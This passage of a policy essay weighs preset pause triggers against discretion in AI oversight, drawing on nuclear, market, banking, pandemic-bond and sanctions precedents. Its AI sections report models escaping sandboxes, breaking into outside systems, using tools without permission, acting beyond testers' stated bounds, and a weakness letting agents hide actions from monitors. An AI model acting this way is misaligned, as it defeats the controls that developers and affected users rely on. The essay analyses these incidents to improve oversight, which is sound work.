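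One clause in the framework is stricter than what OpenAI announced. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework dates from April 2025 and sets out detailed practices only for the lower level, High. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It was still working on the update on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

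Whether OpenAI broke the clause depends partly on how the clause is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI had no Critical standard, so it should have stopped all further development of Astra. On a looser reading, the new security requirements were the standard, and OpenAI had to pause only the work that fell short of them. OpenAI had to specify the safeguards but not publish them, so outsiders can't be sure whether it complied. The looser reading seems more natural, but it lets the company satisfy the clause by writing a standard that fits the work it wants to continue. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It formally designated Astra as Critical four days later.

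The evidence for the designation was strong. In expert tests that OpenAI described, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of a machine. OpenAI took 26 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion. The delay did little harm because OpenAI had already tightened its controls.

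Releasing Astra was a more debatable decision. The framework allows a release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. When the rollout began on 3 September, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber uses for a small group of testers.

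The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Astra before its public release in simulated scenarios where the model could attack software that other programs depend on, although nobody had asked it to. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. In some runs it carried on after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. The results count against OpenAI's claim that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but they don't show that OpenAI broke its framework, because monitoring might have stopped the same attacks in the released product.

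It would be hard to prove a breach with any test result. AI Lab Watch complained in April 2025 that the framework's sections on safeguards do not state how confident OpenAI has to be in them, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Critics could have checked a more specific promise, for example that outside testers would fail to misuse the model in 100 hours of trying.

OpenAI had also adopted rules to prevent deliberative paralysis inside the company. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it, and under the company's framework the group cannot "filibuster". The group therefore cannot block either an urgent pause or a release it considers unsafe, although the company's board can reverse the leadership's decisions. It is unclear how much specialist advice the leadership still gets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*,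 describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

The monitoring that OpenAI added to Astra can affect customers through false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task that runs through the API, the interface that other software uses, just stops. A hospital's scheduling system would probably use the API, so a false alarm could interrupt scheduling.

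### The pauses that events brought about

OpenAI's framework has few rules for what to do after an incident. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it must check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not have to stop anything in the meantime.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems and shut down the service it used to run training programs. It then paused reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through feedback, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said this was not a pause on all research, training or products, but the measures went further than the review the framework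 required.

OpenAI has since written that it "put this commitment into action" by pausing. The commitment is to respond appropriately, perhaps by slowing or stopping, whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, not a rule, because its content isn't settled until OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. OpenAI deserves some credit for choosing to stop, but the commitment doesn't explain why the pause lasted two weeks, since a pause of two days or six months would also have satisfied it.

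The September pause is a better test, because by then OpenAI had its 30-minute rule. During a training run on 20 September, a model exploited an error in the network settings to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, as the rule required when nobody could show that an alarm was false. This is the best evidence in the record that a rule made in advance can work fast enough for an emergency, although the timings are OpenAI's own. The company then went beyond the rule and halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

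That wider pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training, and the company announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the agents succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training.

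The company set the condition for resuming and decided for itself that the condition had been met. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Under the official's rule, a separate review board decides whether to renew the stop. Such a board might also have let training restart after 11 days, but the public would have had a reason to believe that restarting was safe.

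Anthropic halted some testing and training even though version 3.0 had already removed its promise to halt. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately connected to the internet for a test, had taken a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's account of both. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the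 end of August.

Reports disagree about whether the outside evaluations had also resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says Anthropic lifted that pause on 31 August, while Gizmodo found no date for this in the same announcement. A company's blog post about its own pause can leave even attentive journalists unsure whether the pause is over.

A capability threshold would probably not have prompted these halts any sooner. Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

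The halts are also relevant to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Nolan (2026) observed that Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a pause in advanced training over rogue agents. The two companies compete fiercely, yet each held back some training that summer, apparently without any agreement, so fear of falling behind doesn't always stop a company from pausing alone. But these pauses lasted weeks and left much other work running. Neither company has stopped for as long as a hard safety problem might take to solve, which is the case the old promise covered.

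OpenAI probably gave up more by deciding on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, than it would have with a short pause. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but would sometimes use outside tools without permission, even when this could be unsafe.

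OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company giving up a product for safety, and no published threshold required it. Defenders of discretion can fairly cite it. But because OpenAI had not published its standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a fixed standard or the company raised the standard after the problems of that summer. A company that raises an unpublished standard under pressure could also lower it under pressure from investors.

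OpenAI had paused internal access to another model earlier in 2026. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI later restored limited access under new controls, which it has since loosened to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company has had more practice at stopping than its framework might suggest, though most of it was unplanned. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, promised safety drills, but the 2025 version prioritised continuous attempts to break the safeguards over drills. Those attempts can find a weak safeguard, but only a drill would show whether the staff on duty know that they may stop a test. This was among the things that were unclear at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident.

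### Commitments written after the fact

To get around rewritten promises, some people who favour a pause propose *retroactive* if-then commitments. Companies would act as if they had written commitments several years ago and do now whatever they would have promised then. Somebody in 2020 might have pledged to pause if an AI system seemed to deceive people or faked agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close. Nobody knows which protections would be adequate, so on this argument companies should pause until safety researchers agree on some and the companies have fully implemented them. If a company objects that its models have not clearly met the condition, the proponents' answer is that a pause is due as soon as a system looks potentially dangerous.

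The proposal addresses a real weakness, which is that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them and tend to base each new threshold on what has become normal. If researchers had heard in 2020 that an AI company's agents would break into another company's servers, many would probably have expected a halt much longer than two weeks.

But a rule that someone imagines today lacks most of the benefits of a rule made early. Hospitals could not have planned around it, and whoever imagines it knows what has happened since and can choose wording that gives the verdict they want. A real pledge from that period might also have been badly wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that looks harmless by present standards, and a strict pledge written with the same caution could have stopped AI development over very little danger.

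The condition for restarting is also a problem, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and a pause that lasts until they agree might never end. People who think further development is too dangerous may accept this, since deadlock would leave the world roughly as it is. Anyone who hopes to resume development would want to know in advance how much agreement is enough.

A more modest version would judge each model by the policy in force when its training began. A company could still correct its thresholds, but only for models it had not yet started training, so it could not use a revision to escape an imminent pause. Any model that Anthropic began training before February 2026 would have stayed under the promise to pause. It is hard to tell whether that would have changed anything in July, because the promise covered missing protections, not incidents during tests.

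### Red lines that somebody else sets

Outsiders could write the rules instead of developers. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One was having a third party set clear red lines, and halting development or release immediately if a model crossed one. Depending on the kind of risk, between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts agreed that this would be effective.

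That support was enough to put red lines among the survey's eight priority measures, but it was lower than support for reporting incidents (70 to 91 per cent) or for independent audits before release (62 to 87 per cent). For at least one kind of risk, nearly half of the experts did not agree that automatic halts would help. Since 97 per cent thought red lines were technically possible, feasibility was not the main obstacle. Fewer than 8 per cent of the experts worked in industry, so most of the doubters did not work for companies with products to sell. Support may have been lower partly because the survey included harms such as bias and damage to democratic processes, which build up gradually, with no obvious moment to stop.

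Uuk and colleagues note that the survey assumed each measure would be required by law, carried out well by companies and overseen by competent regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI were acting under almost the opposite conditions, so their conduct is poor evidence about how red lines imposed from outside would work. An outside body would at least be harder for a company to overrule, but it would also have to find out quickly that a model had crossed a line. When Anthropic tried to contact organisations that its models had broken into, the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

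## How have preset triggers worked in other fields?

American nuclear plants, stock exchanges and banks have worked under preset triggers for decades. A World Bank fund for pandemics and the United Nations' sanctions on Iran also used them, for shorter periods. Most of the people bound by these rules could not rewrite them alone when they became inconvenient, so these cases are a better test of such rules than the AI companies' promises are. The results vary widely.

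### Fifteen minutes at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every nuclear power plant to set emergency action levels, which are conditions that staff can check on their instruments, such as a radiation reading above a set value or a power cut longer than a set time. Each level belongs to one of four classes of emergency, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". Once the instruments show that the plant has passed a level, staff have 15 minutes to classify the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Under federal regulations (eCFR), they must notify the NRC immediately after that, and no later than an hour after declaring the emergency.

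Staff have to know when each time limit starts. In a practice question for plant staff on the study site nostem, *Q69 — Emergency Plan / Primary Communicator / Notification Timing*, the correct answer is that the 15 minutes for the call begin at classification. The wrong answers include starting when the communicator acknowledges the shift manager's briefing or when the contact form is complete, either of which would let a slow handover push back the deadline. The NRC added the time limit for classification only in 2011. Before that, a plant that was slow to classify an event could still make its call on time.

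The NRC wrote the original rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. It published a proposal that December, invited comments for 60 days, and held four regional workshops with officials, utilities and the public. It issued the final rule in August 1980, about eight months after the proposal. Plants must also agree their first action levels with state and local authorities and review them with those authorities every year. This consultation is close to what defenders of advance deliberation want for AI, although the public could only comment and the NRC made the decision.

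Nuclear plants practise the rule regularly, including in a full exercise with the authorities at least every two years, which inspectors observe. The NRC also tracks how often staff classify emergencies and notify the authorities correctly and on time, in both drills and real events, and increases its oversight if the share falls below 90 per cent. A shift manager may declare an emergency on judgment alone when no action level fits, which gives some protection against events that nobody foresaw.

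The NRC can use sensitive triggers because an unusual event, the first step, leads only to some telephone calls. Shutting off a model that hospitals use is disruptive from the first minute. The drafters of the official's rule could still copy the graded classes. One unauthorised connection might oblige the developer to warn the hospitals, which would get out their paper schedules, and only a failure to restrict the model would lead to the shut-off.

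Serious accidents at American nuclear plants have been so rare since 1980 that the evidence for the rule comes mostly from drills and minor events. The rule also depends on working instruments, so a deadline for classifying the emergency would not have helped the staff at Fukushima, who had lost most of theirs.

### When traders see the halt coming

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force concluded that exchanges should design trading halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts a year later.

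The present rule stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

The S&P 500 index fell by 7 per cent on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread, and on 16 March the fall took one second. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds in time on each occasion, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The firms that distribute market data had been testing the system four times a year, and each exchange had to join at least two of the tests. The weakest part was at CME, the Chicago futures exchange,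 where staff waited to hear of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand, about a minute late.

The Working Group, made up of the exchanges, their self-regulatory body and advisers from trading firms, concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm, but its members were judging their own work. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* was a little less favourable. It compared trading records and found that prices swung more just after the market reopened, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so the study also concluded that the halts helped to steady the market.

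China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016 and dropped it within the week. If the CSI 300, an index of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell by 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. Falls in the index triggered both halts on the first day and again on 7 January. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that on the second occasion the index was down 5 per cent at 9.42 am. The fall reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed at 9.59, 29 minutes after it had opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that the halts had not been the main cause of the slump but had a "magnet effect".

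The magnet effect occurs when investors sell early because they expect a trading halt. Suppose an investor has to sell some shares today to repay a loan. When the index is down 4.5 per cent and a halt looks close, selling at once is safer because the investor cannot sell during a halt. The sale pushes prices down slightly, which brings the halt nearer and gives the next investor the same reason to hurry. Prices can fall to the threshold even though nobody has learned anything new about the companies.

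*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically. In the model, prices become far more volatile as the market nears the threshold, which makes the market more likely to reach it. Prices are also generally lower than in a market without a halt, as MIT Sloan explains. China's thresholds probably made the effect worse because they were so close together. After the first halt, investors in China were two percentage points away from being unable to sell until the next day, whereas American investors are six points away from another 15-minute pause.

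Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and made trading take longer to settle on a price. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between China's two thresholds. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges on March 2020 found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, whereas the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold.

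One of the Working Group's arguments against a magnet effect was that prices kept falling after the halts but the decline never reached 13 per cent. This is weak evidence about the 7 per cent threshold, because the effect should appear before a halt, not after it. The Working Group's better example is 11 March, when the index fell by 6.07 per cent and then rose, but that is only one day.

An AI rule could have the same problem. A developer that expects a threshold to block its next release might hurry the model out before the tests are finished. A model inclined to copy itself would have a reason to do so sooner if it could tell that a shut-off was close. Both are conjectures, but they are reasons against putting a warning stage just below a full stop, as China did.

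### A measure that falls too late

During the banking crisis of the 1980s, American regulators often knew a bank was in trouble and did too little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 cases and judged that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37. In 1991 GAO's *Bank Supervision* called for a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to particular unsafe practices.

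The same year, Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action". Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank that drops below the minimum must limit its growth and produce a plan to restore its capital. If it becomes "critically undercapitalised", regulators generally have 90 days to close it or find another solution. The law was meant to take away the option of waiting, the temptation that Kydland and Prescott describe.

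The law appeared to work for 15 years, until the financial crisis began in 2007. The number of banks in the undercapitalised categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* attributed this partly to a strong economy and warned that capital is a lagging indicator, which changes only after the trouble has started. Between the start of the crisis and the middle of 2011, more than 300 banks failed, costing the fund that insures deposits almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

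The capital triggers fired too late to help much. American Banker's *GAO* reports that auditors found failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the deposit insurance fund nearly as much as those that had not. *Fixing prompt corrective action* goes further, claiming that failed banks lost more on average after the law than before it. This comparison may be unfair, because the 2008 crisis was unusually severe and any rule would have looked worse in it.

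Capital lags behind a bank's troubles. The bank makes careless loans, then borrowers miss payments, and its capital falls only when it records the losses. Its managers have some choice about when to record them. By the time capital falls below the threshold, the regulator may be unable to save the bank.

The GAO had warned Congress in 1991 that capital was typically a lagging indicator in the cases it examined. Legislators probably chose capital anyway because banks already reported it and everyone could see whether a bank had fallen below a number. A trigger based on "unsafe practices" would have left regulators to decide what was unsafe, and Congress was trying to limit that discretion. People drafting an AI rule face the same choice when they consider a trigger that requires confirmed harm, as the Californian law does for stolen model weights.

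The GAO later studied credit unions (banks that their members own), which work under a similar rule. Those that survived were more likely to have faced corrective action early, before their capital had fallen far. This suggests that acting sooner helps, though a credit union that declines slowly gives its regulator more time to act and is also more likely to survive anyway. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing capital as the trigger with a ratio that accounts for loans borrowers have stopped repaying, which should reveal a weak bank long before it fails.

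### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because governments had been slow to pay for the fight against Ebola in West Africa. Part of it was insurance for the world's poorest countries. Investors bought bonds that earned interest, and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

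- at least 250 cases in total, with more than 20 per cent of them confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for the World Bank's loans
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in the number of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began

Covid had far exceeded the World Bank pandemic bonds' thresholds for cases and deaths when the 12-week waiting period ended on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a trade publication. The growth condition was met last, on 31 March. An independent firm needed data from that week and the next to confirm this, so it did not report until 16 April. *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout* (Strohecker, 2020) covered the news four days later, when it was still unclear when the money would arrive. On 27 April the World Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, and it had transferred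 all of it by the end of September.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, 0.62 per cent of the world's total. This is a reasonable defence, since the worst was still to come for those countries. But Artemis reports that by 24 April they had 35,195 cases, more than seven times as many, and had not yet received any money. During that time, the firm checked the growth rate and the World Bank prepared to share out the funds.

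Every condition probably had a purpose. The 12-week requirement excluded outbreaks that died out sooner, and requiring a second week of data kept one bad count from triggering a payout. Investors who stood to lose their money would have wanted both. The conditions were also hard to manipulate, because they relied on World Health Organization data and an outside firm. But all these protections guarded against false alarms, and together they made it almost certain that any payout would come late.

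The facility also had a "cash window", from which a committee could pay out at its discretion, and this worked better than the insurance. Money moved within days of the committee's approval. The window paid $61.4 million towards two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The second killed more than 2,000 people, yet the insurance paid nothing, because its conditions required deaths to spread across a border and very few people died outside the country. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020. The facility is the clearest of the five cases in which people with discretion did better than a rule, though they had the advantage of an existing committee and money already in the bank.

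### A vote that cannot block action

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. In 2015, governments agreed to lift UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Under these rules, Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions' return if Iran broke the agreement.

Resolution 2231 avoids the difficulty by making the return of sanctions the default. According to UN News (2025), any party to the agreement can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If no such resolution passes by then, the old sanctions return automatically, even if the Council is still debating. A permanent member can therefore use its veto only to bring the sanctions back.

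France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. That was too few to pass, so nobody needed a veto. A week later, China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, as UN News' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025) reports. The 30 days ran out on 27 September and the sanctions returned.

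The clause therefore worked as its drafters intended, despite opposition from two permanent members, but it did not make anyone act quickly. France's representative told the Council that Iran had chosen to stop keeping its commitments in 2019, six years earlier. The clause removes the veto, but a government still has to decide to give notice, and the Europeans preferred to keep negotiating. Even in September 2025, the United Kingdom was offering to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in and addressed concerns over its uranium. The resolution's approaching expiry probably forced the decision, because the power to restore sanctions would have lapsed with it on 18 October.

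With the default reversed, the argument also shifted to whether the three governments had used the clause properly. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports the objection that they had skipped a dispute procedure that allows 35 days for a settlement. The United Kingdom replied that the resolution required only a notification. A similar dispute arose in August 2020, when the United States tried to use the clause two years after leaving the agreement. Most of the Council held that the United States was no longer a party and ignored the attempt. Russia and China, both large trading partners, have not accepted the return of the sanctions in 2025 either, which makes the sanctions weaker than the text suggests.

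The clause still suggests the most direct answer so far to deliberative paralysis in AI. Suppose that the developer, the duty official or a national hospital association could each give notice that a model was out of control. A forum of stakeholders would then have 12 hours to vote to keep it in service, and without such a vote the model would be shut down. The forum could deliberate during the emergency, but failing to reach a decision would no longer keep the model running. Under the official's rule, by contrast, a deadlock ends the stop and the model goes back into service.

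If the default were reversed, a deadlocked forum would leave the hospitals without their scheduling system even if the alarm was false. The list of those who may give notice would need to be short and should not include rival developers. The rule should also define who is on the list more carefully than the Iran agreement did. Twelve hours might be too long to wait, so the official would still need the power to order a provisional stop on the first night.

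### What the better rules have in common

| Rule | Timing of the measure | Practice | If nobody decides anything more | Main way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear action levels | Mostly before the harm | Regular drills, with inspectors | No declaration, and the plant has broken the rule | Slow classification |
| US trading halts | During the fall | Tests four times a year | Trading stops | Selling early, though evidence is mixed |
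| Chinese trading halts | During the fall | New that week | Trading stops | Selling early |
| Bank capital categories | Often after the harm | Routine use, but in good years | Regulators must still take the required steps | Recording losses late |
| Pandemic bonds | After wide spread | None with a payout | The bonds pay, once the firm has done its sums | Little |
| Iran sanctions clause | No measure, only a party's judgment | One disputed attempt | Sanctions return after 30 days | Disputing the notice |

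A trigger's timing seems to matter most. The capital rule and the pandemic bonds were firmly binding, but they failed because the numbers that triggered them changed after the damage had begun. Drafters keep choosing such numbers because they are hard to dispute. Reactors are unusual because their early warning signs are also fairly clear.

Automatic action helps less than its supporters might expect. China's halts were fully automatic and did damage without anyone deciding to trigger them. A nuclear declaration depends instead on a named person with a deadline and a lot of practice. An automatic default is most useful where people are reluctant to act, as with the Security Council. Where people are willing to act but do not know what is happening, as at OpenAI in June 2026, it adds little unless the trigger detects something they have missed.

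The effect of practice is harder to judge. The American exchanges had rehearsed and the Chinese exchanges had not used their rule before, but the two systems also had different thresholds, and individual investors dominate the Chinese market. Still, rehearsals can at least expose gaps like CME's. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has similar timing to the nuclear rule, but the company has published no record like the NRC's of how often staff meet the deadline in drills.

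### Sixteen emergencies in a row

The comparison with AI fails on calibration, the use of past events to decide where to set a threshold. The S&P 500 has fallen by 7 per cent within a day only 16 times since 1962, or about one trading day in 900, but the exchanges also have records of what the index did on all the other days.

The thresholds for halting trading on US stock markets took several attempts to set. Halts were first triggered in October 1997, at falls of about 4.5 and 7 per cent, and the second closed the market for the day. Staff at the US securities regulator found little sign that trading was breaking down, and noted that the market had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. They treated the episode as a false alarm, and the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. In May 2010 the market dropped about 9 per cent and recovered within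 minutes without triggering a halt, which was treated as a missed alarm. The present thresholds are a compromise between halting trading unnecessarily and failing to halt it when needed.

Nobody can calibrate an AI shut-off like this yet. In the illustrative cost model, the rule lost its advantage over deliberation if it missed more than about 18 per cent of emergencies. An official would need to see the trigger catch 16 real emergencies in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate was below that threshold. There have not been 16 AI emergencies. Models also change so quickly that an emergency in 2026 may reveal little about one in 2028.

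False alarms are easier to study than missed emergencies. A developer could run a proposed trigger over a year of ordinary logs and count how often it would have fired, much as the American regulator's staff counted earlier falls in the market. Simulated attacks could show whether the trigger catches the emergencies its drafters have imagined, but neither method measures how often it would miss other kinds.

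AI also differs in who measures the danger. Anyone can look up the S&P 500, which its publisher recalculates every second, but an AI developer runs most of the tests on its own models and keeps the logs. That makes it more like a bank that decides when to record its losses. Even honest testers disagree about what a model can do. Action levels don't change the physics of a reactor core, but an AI system may adjust to a threshold, as traders do.

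The exchanges could correct their mistakes because the market survived them. If an AI trigger misses an emergency that does irreversible harm, its drafters may not get to adjust the threshold afterwards. This favors setting early triggers low and attaching measures that cause little disruption, as the nuclear plants do, and revising the triggers after every false alarm.

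## What limits have constitutions put on emergency powers?

The duty official's rule gives no guidance if a model does damage through connections that its permissions allow. Somebody then needs the power to act on judgment, as a shift manager at an American nuclear plant can when no action level fits. Stakeholders would want assurance that the official will use this power only in emergencies and give it up afterwards. Constitutions have dealt with the same problem for more than two thousand years. Nine in ten now contain emergency provisions, according to *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021), and 99 governments declared a state of emergency during the first wave of Covid.

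### Six months and no renewal

In the Roman Republic, two consuls shared executive power for one-year terms. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the limits on this office. A consul could not appoint himself. The dictator had to suppress an uprising or repel an attack, and he could not start an offensive war. He depended on the Senate for money and had to leave office within six months, with no renewal. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit.

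The consuls had to hand power to somebody else, so they had good reason not to declare an emergency unless they needed to. The arrangement lasted only as long as powerful Romans respected it. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Caesar became dictator without the six-month limit.

Ackerman does not want modern countries to copy Rome, because voters choose experienced leaders and it would be odd to replace them when the work is hardest. An AI agency could more easily separate the roles as Rome did, with one official deciding whether an emergency exists and a second, on call at another agency, choosing the measure to take.

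### Powers from a constitution or from a statute

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, distinguish two modern approaches to emergency powers. In the constitutional model, which descends from Rome, the constitution itself provides extra powers for emergencies. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the executive special powers. Ferejohn and Pasquino observed that established democracies had mostly come to rely on statutes, even where their constitutions offered emergency powers. *Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions* explains that, for either model, Ferejohn and Pasquino ask who declares the emergency, who exercises which powers, and who decides when normal government resumes.

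The AI official's powers would almost certainly come from a statute. A legislature can write a statute specifically for AI and amend it as models change, which is much harder with a constitution. But emergency measures in ordinary statutes tend to become permanent. Bjørnskov and Voigt mention this as one argument for putting emergency powers in a constitution. Another is that a constitution can protect people from their own urge to "do something" after a disaster.

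### Making an emergency harder to continue

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ackerman feared a cycle in which each new attack would lead politicians to pass repressive laws that outlasted the panic. He proposed letting the government act at once but making its emergency powers steadily harder to extend.

| Period | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| The first week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone |
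| The next two or three months | A majority of the legislature |
| The next two months | 60 per cent |
| The next two months | 70 per cent |
| Each two months after that | 80 per cent |

If a vote falls short, the emergency ends. Ackerman gives several reasons for raising the required majority each time. He had in mind the detention of suspects without the usual evidence, and six months in a cell disrupts a life far more than a week does. Repeated approval by a bare majority would also make emergency powers seem normal. A governing party could campaign as the nation's saviour, which is harder if it needs the opposition's votes to continue the emergency. A president who expects to need those votes later may also use the powers more gently from the start.

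The same president would also have a stronger motive to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition majority would have to publish a report within a year.

South Africa has a simpler version, in which Parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it for up to three months by simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. When Ackerman was writing, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have met that threshold alone. Poland has a firmer limit of 90 days, with a single 60-day extension. Ackerman thinks Poland's limit is a mistake, because a government that still faces a real danger on day 151 will be tempted to break the law.

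Ackerman's schedule of rising majorities makes more sense for powers over people, such as searching offices or seizing a company's servers, than for shutting off a model. Suppose a forum of 15 stakeholders reviewed the official's shut-off on this schedule. In the last stage, the shut-off would need 12 votes to continue, so any four members could put the model back into service by voting against it. People might then be exposed again to a model that nobody has fixed, whereas ending emergency detention gives people back their liberty.

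Ackerman also doubts that a careful definition of "emergency" can restrain a government by itself. He argues that a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch the wording, and that the public will probably listen more to the president than to the lawyers on the other side. He thinks definitions help when someone else must also agree that the facts fit them. If he is right, stakeholders should spend less time perfecting the conditions under which an official may act and more time choosing who checks that those conditions are met.

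### Trusting the executive, or letting it break the law

Some scholars think these checks are useless or harmful in a crisis. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive, which has better information and can act faster and in secret. They accept that governments make mistakes in emergencies but see no good evidence that judges would make fewer. They add in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

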